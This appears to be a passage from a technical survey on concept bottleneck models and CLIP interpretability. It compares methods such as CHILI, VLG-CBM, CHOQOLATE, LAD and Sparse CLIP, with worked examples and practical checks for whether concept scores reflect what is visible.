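For a single head, the values $A_{i,l,h}$ form a map of the picture. CHILI first smooths this map with a median filter, which removes isolated peaks. Vision transformers tend to store information about the whole picture in a few patches, so the position of such a peak means little. CHILI then measures how well each head locates things. It takes the patches where the smoothed map is above its average and compares them with the true outline of a concept in the picture. The overlap divided by the combined area is the intersection over union (IoU). Averaged over many pictures and concepts, it gives the head a weight:

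$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The share $w_{l,h}$ of the smoothed map goes to the object part of the score and the rest to the context part. A bottleneck built with CHILI uses only the object part.

Suppose there are only two heads and $\alpha = 2$. Head A has an average IoU of 0.6 and head B of 0.1, so their weights are 0.70 and 0.18. Their invented contributions to the score for "tail" are:

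| Photo of a cat | Head A | Head B | Full score | Object part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail visible | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.060 |
| Tail hidden | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.032 |

The difference between the photos shrinks from 0.04 in the full score to 0.028 in the object part, but it becomes easier to detect. If head B's contribution varies by 0.05 from one cat photo to the next, that variation is larger than the difference in the full score. In the object part, the same variation is 0.009, less than the 0.028 difference.

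The hidden tail still scores 0.032 because each head has the same weight for every picture and concept. The "object part" therefore includes everything that well-localising heads contribute, from anywhere in the picture.

CHILI made the scores better at separating photographs with a part from photographs of the same class without it. The AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Even with CHILI, the photograph without the part scores higher in 40% to 47% of pairs. Classification accuracy fell by less than one point on each dataset but, as with random words, accuracy doesn't show what the scores measure.

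CHILI needs outlines of concepts to set the weights, and few datasets include such outlines. It also doesn't account for patches exchanging information from layer to layer, so a late layer's contribution from the patch showing a cat's tail may partly reflect the rest of the cat.

### Tying each concept to a region

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, cut the picture into patches and give each one to CLIP as a separate image, so that a patch's surroundings can't affect its scores. For example, a cat's face in one patch can't raise the score for "tail" in another. For each patch, they keep the few concepts with the highest scores (seven for birds). They also learn a prototype for each concept, a vector that represents how the classifier typically encodes the matching regions. Training pushes the classifier to base each concept's score on the regions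 that resemble that concept's prototype.

One test of this was to black out the part that a concept refers to. On birds, the new model's concept score kept 79% of its value on average, compared with 87% for the label-free bottleneck and 90% for VLG-CBM. Together with the average drop of 0.18, the 79% figure implies that the new model's score fell from about 0.85 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new model relies more on the right region than the others do, but its score for a part still tends to stay high after the part is blacked out.

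Smaller patches exclude more of the surroundings, but they made localisation worse. Jeon and colleagues explain that a very small patch doesn't contain enough context for CLIP to identify which part of the bird it shows. The method also assigns seven concepts to every patch, even if none fits. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits CLIP's biases.

### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, gets its concept labels from an object detector instead of CLIP. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, and the detector, Grounding DINO, tries to draw a box around each one in the training pictures. A concept counts as present if the detector finds a box with enough confidence. The method drops concepts that never get a box, which removes invisible ones such as "loud music". It also trains on crops that show a single box, with only that box's concept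 labelled as present.

When each class was limited to about five concepts, VLG-CBM was at least 4.27 points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were in the picture. On ImageNet's animals, GPT-4o detected 75.7% of these concepts for VLG-CBM and 57.8% for the label-free bottleneck. GPT-4o may make some of the same associations as CLIP, so these figures could be too high.

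Better labels didn't make VLG-CBM's concept scores depend much on the relevant part of the image. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the relevant part of an animal, the scores kept 98.7% of their value. The way VLG-CBM makes its labels may contribute to this. Its detector searches a picture only for the concepts listed for that picture's class, and every other concept counts as absent. Suppose two species have striped wings, but the language model listed striped wings for only one. All pictures of the other species then get the label "no striped wings", and the easiest way to reproduce these labels is to recognise the species. The detector also makes mistakes, and it missed most concepts on the plain coloured shapes of Elements.

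### A few human labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues use CLIP's image embeddings but not its judgement of which words fit. Experts label the concepts in a few pictures, and a Gaussian process spreads these labels to the rest. This is a statistical model that predicts a picture's label from labelled pictures nearby. The influence of one embedding $z'$ on another, $z$, falls with the distance between them:

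$$K(z,z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\rho$ sets how far a label reaches and $\alpha$ now sets the scale of the scores. The model also reports how uncertain it is. Debole and colleagues start with 40 fully labelled pictures, then add 60 pictures in each of five rounds and have experts label the concepts about which the model is least certain.

The table gives the concept AUROC after 340 pictures. The second column shows the best of three bottlenecks that use no human concept labels, and the third shows an ordinary bottleneck trained on the same number of labelled pictures.

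| Dataset | No human labels | Ordinary, 340 pictures | Gaussian process, 340 pictures | Ordinary, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

On the first two datasets, nearly all of the gain comes from the human labels rather than the Gaussian process, which helps more on skin lesions and birds. The Gaussian process also gives far more accurate probabilities than the other methods, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04 on every dataset, against at least 0.14 for the rest. This lets a user see which concepts the model is unsure about.

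These results don't show that the scores depend on what is visible, because the test pools all the birds in CUB. A model that recognises a species can predict its usual concepts without seeing them. CHILI's much lower figures come from a harder comparison within one class. On CelebA, the predicted concepts still carried a lot of information about one another, with a disentanglement of 0.40 compared with 0.75 for full supervision. Comparing birds of the same species with and without a visible part would show how much 340 labelled pictures help a model predict concepts from what is visible.

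The amount of labelling work depends on the length of the concept list. Labelling 340 pictures with the 4,751 concepts that Ozdemir and colleagues use for ImageNet would take about 1.6 million judgements. That is far fewer than six billion, but 340 pictures are too few to include one from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Showing a group of words instead of one

If CLIP can't separate "muzzle" from "tail", an explanation can present them together. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, start from photographs of cats, dogs and cars, where the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together. Their method combines all the concept scores into eight nodes and predicts the class from these. If $u_j$ is the score of concept $j$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the value of a node is

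$$\sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<k}\big(b_{jk}\min(u_j,u_k) + c_{jk}\max(u_j,u_k)\big).$$

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so the node is a weighted average in which some of the weight can go to the minimum or maximum of a pair of concept scores. The minimum is high only if both concepts score high, but the maximum is high if either does. A concept's importance is its own weight $a_j$ plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to. If "ear" has a weight of 0.4, "muzzle" 0.2 and the maximum of the two 0.4, their importances are 0.6 and 0.4.

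The user sees each node as a cloud of words, sized by importance. On the photographs of cats, dogs and cars, one node combined "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another combined "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine". With eight nodes, accuracy was similar to that of other methods, but eight were too few for the 200 species in CUB, where accuracy was only 34.2%.

A cloud of words more accurately reflects what CLIP's scores can distinguish, but it is less specific. "Ear, muzzle, torso" gives the user little more information than "animal", and a reader may still assume that all three are visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues rate a node as coherent if its concepts' CLIP scores correlate, so a node made of "boat" and "harbour" would rate well even for empty harbours. Because the weights can't be negative, the explanation also can't show that a missing concept counted in favour of a class, as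 when the lack of ears suggests a car.

The groups can help remove a known bias. On Waterbirds, deleting the background concepts from the trained nodes raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 46.5% to 68.3%, though the result varied by about 10 points between runs. Leaving those concepts out before training gave 60.3%. The user has to know which concepts to delete, and the dictionary must be short, since the number of weights per node is the square of the number of concepts. With 10,000 concepts, each node would have 100 million weights.

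### Learning the directions first

Some methods, like that of Zhao and colleagues, learn directions from images and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which *CHOQOLATE* cites, is another example.

The naming step usually picks the word whose text embedding is closest to the direction, which brings back the association problem. Suppose a direction responds to calm water, with or without boats. Captions of such pictures often mention boats, so the direction may have a cosine of 0.26 with the embedding of "boat" and only 0.25 with that of "water". The direction then gets the name "boat", and the explanation of an empty lake contains "boat" even though the direction detected water correctly. A wrong name affects every explanation that uses the direction, but a person can fix them all by looking at the pictures that activate the direction and correcting its name once.

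Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order and fix the names first. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), explains an existing classifier without changing it. For each class, a language model suggests 25 concepts. To find where a concept is, LAD draws a small red circle at one place in the picture, computes the CLIP score for the concept, and repeats this across a grid. The resulting maps form a matrix $S$ with one row per place and one column per concept. If $A$ holds the classifier's own features at the same places, LAD looks for a matrix $W$ without negative entries that makes

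$$\lVert A - S W^\top\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. Column $k$ of $W$ is then the classifier's direction for concept $k$. For a new picture, LAD keeps $W$ and works out how much of each direction the classifier's features contain.

On 500 ImageNet classes, removing the most important concepts strongly degraded the predictions, with a deletion score of 0.902 (higher is better), compared with 0.507 when Akash and colleagues let the method learn $S$ freely. CLIP's maps therefore lead to directions that matter more to the classifier. But if CLIP's map for "boat" highlights water, the direction called "boat" will represent water, and removing it will still change the prediction. The red circle leaves the rest of the picture in view, so the surroundings can influence every map. As with TEXTER, the concepts also come from a list written for the class being explained. Repeating the test with maps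 for random words would show whether the names contribute anything.

### Do learned directions come out the same each time?

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that retraining a sparse autoencoder reproduces its most-used directions but few of the others. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods on the same CLIP encoder, pairing each direction with its closest match from another run. Across dictionary sizes, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.37 for Matryoshka autoencoders and 0.67 for TopK autoencoders.

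The ConSDL paper attributes part of the instability to autoencoders computing their weights in a single step. These weights are often not the best ones for the current directions, and training then adjusts the directions to fit them. ConSDL instead solves a small optimisation problem for every input, similar to the one that SpLiCE solves. It also penalises directions that are active together and nearly parallel. These changes raised the average cosine to 0.78. In the largest dictionary, about 9,000 of 12,288 directions had a cosine above 0.7 with their partners, compared with 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. The extra directions were often more specific. For example, the standard autoencoder had one direction for "beer bottle", while ConSDL had separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

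A high average cosine can be misleading. Without the penalty, it was higher in the largest dictionary (0.85 instead of 0.78), but 5,564 directions were near-copies of others. Stable directions can also have wrong names. If CLIP's text encoder places "boat" nearest to calm water, every run will find the same direction and give it the same wrong name. ConSDL is slower to train, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

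A learned direction can also be active on unrelated parts of an image. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) shows a direction for a park bench that was also active on the grass. Liao, Yang and Wei group neighbouring patches that belong together and train the autoencoder to treat each group as a unit. In one layer, this raised the overlap between directions and the regions they match best from 0.516 to 0.594. They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that processes images, so the result may not carry over to CLIP.

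### Training with fuller captions

The remedies so far leave CLIP's training unchanged, but fuller captions would change what training rewards the encoder for learning. In the invented harbour collection, captions mention only 48% of the visible boats, so learning to separate empty harbours from the others lowers the average loss by 0.003. If every caption named exactly what is visible, the same skill would lower it by 0.025, about eight times as much.

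The direct evidence for fuller captions is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how high absent concepts score. Schrodi and colleagues found that fuller captions narrow the modality gap, and that a model's embeddings most strongly represent what its captions name. Completing web captions by hand is also expensive. A captioning model could do it, but if it adds boats to the captions of empty harbours, CLIP will learn the error that fuller captions were meant to remove.

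### Building sparse features into training

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026), developed at Meta, makes the embedding itself readable. It keeps CLIP's loss but sets negative numbers in the encoders' output to zero and makes that output 72 times as long, with 55,296 numbers instead of 768. In an ordinary embedding, negative terms in the scalar product can cancel positive ones. Sparse CLIP has no negative terms, so training can lower the score of a wrong pair only by making the image and text embeddings overlap less. Most numbers end up at zero, and in the main model about 365 are active for a typical picture.

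Qin and colleagues trained this model on 2.2 billion image–text pairs. Its zero-shot accuracy averaged 75.6% over six benchmarks, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It did worse at search, ranking the right COCO photograph first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse embeddings concentrate on the main subject of a picture, which would be a drawback when explanations should also cover the background.

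Most of Qin and colleagues' features respond to both images and texts, whereas the autoencoders that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on finished models used separate directions for each. Shared features are simpler to name, because Qin and colleagues can run 98,619 words through the text encoder and see which ones activate a feature most. One feature responds to photographs of dogs, drawn dog logos and the written word "dog".

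Sparse CLIP still learns from which texts accompany which images, so its features can contain the same associations. One feature responds to British money, buildings and food, while the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. Calling it "London" would be wrong for a picture of a banknote. Qin and colleagues also attached a language model to the encoders and tested it for hallucination, the description of things that aren't there. The language model scored 82.0 with the main sparse encoder, 80.7 with a sparser one and 80.8 with the ordinary one, so sparsity made little difference. They did not compare pictures with and without a concept. Sparse CLIP also doesn't explain existing versions of CLIP, so anyone who wants these features has to use the new model or train one from scratch.

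### Checks that a user can run today

A random-word baseline is easy to run. It replaces the concept list with the same number of random words and retrains the final classifier, using the same number of concepts per class. If accuracy hardly changes, it is not evidence that the concepts' names are meaningful, so the names need a separate test.

Repeating an explanation after a small change that shouldn't matter shows how stable it is. For a method with a fixed dictionary, the test is to remove one of the words it listed and see whether a word for something absent from the picture takes its place, as "sailboat" did for "harbour". For learned directions, the test is to train twice with different random starting values and keep only the directions that appear both times. The names given to these directions also need checking, preferably on pictures that activate them moderately as well as on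 those that activate them most.

If a concept is visible, researchers can cover it and measure how far its score falls. They can then cover an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture for comparison, because a black rectangle can lower a score just by making the picture look unusual. If covering the concept lowers its score no more than covering the other area does, the score probably comes from something else.

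The most informative check copies the test with the cats' tails. For each concept that matters to the explanation, collect pictures of the same class with and without it, taken from similar distances, and compute the AUROC of the concept's score. With $n$ pictures in each group, a useless score will land within about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}$$

of 0.5 in 95% of such tests. That is ±0.11 for 50 pictures per group and ±0.06 for 200. The 0.596 that CHILI reached on ImageNet would not stand out from chance in the smaller test, but it would in the larger one.
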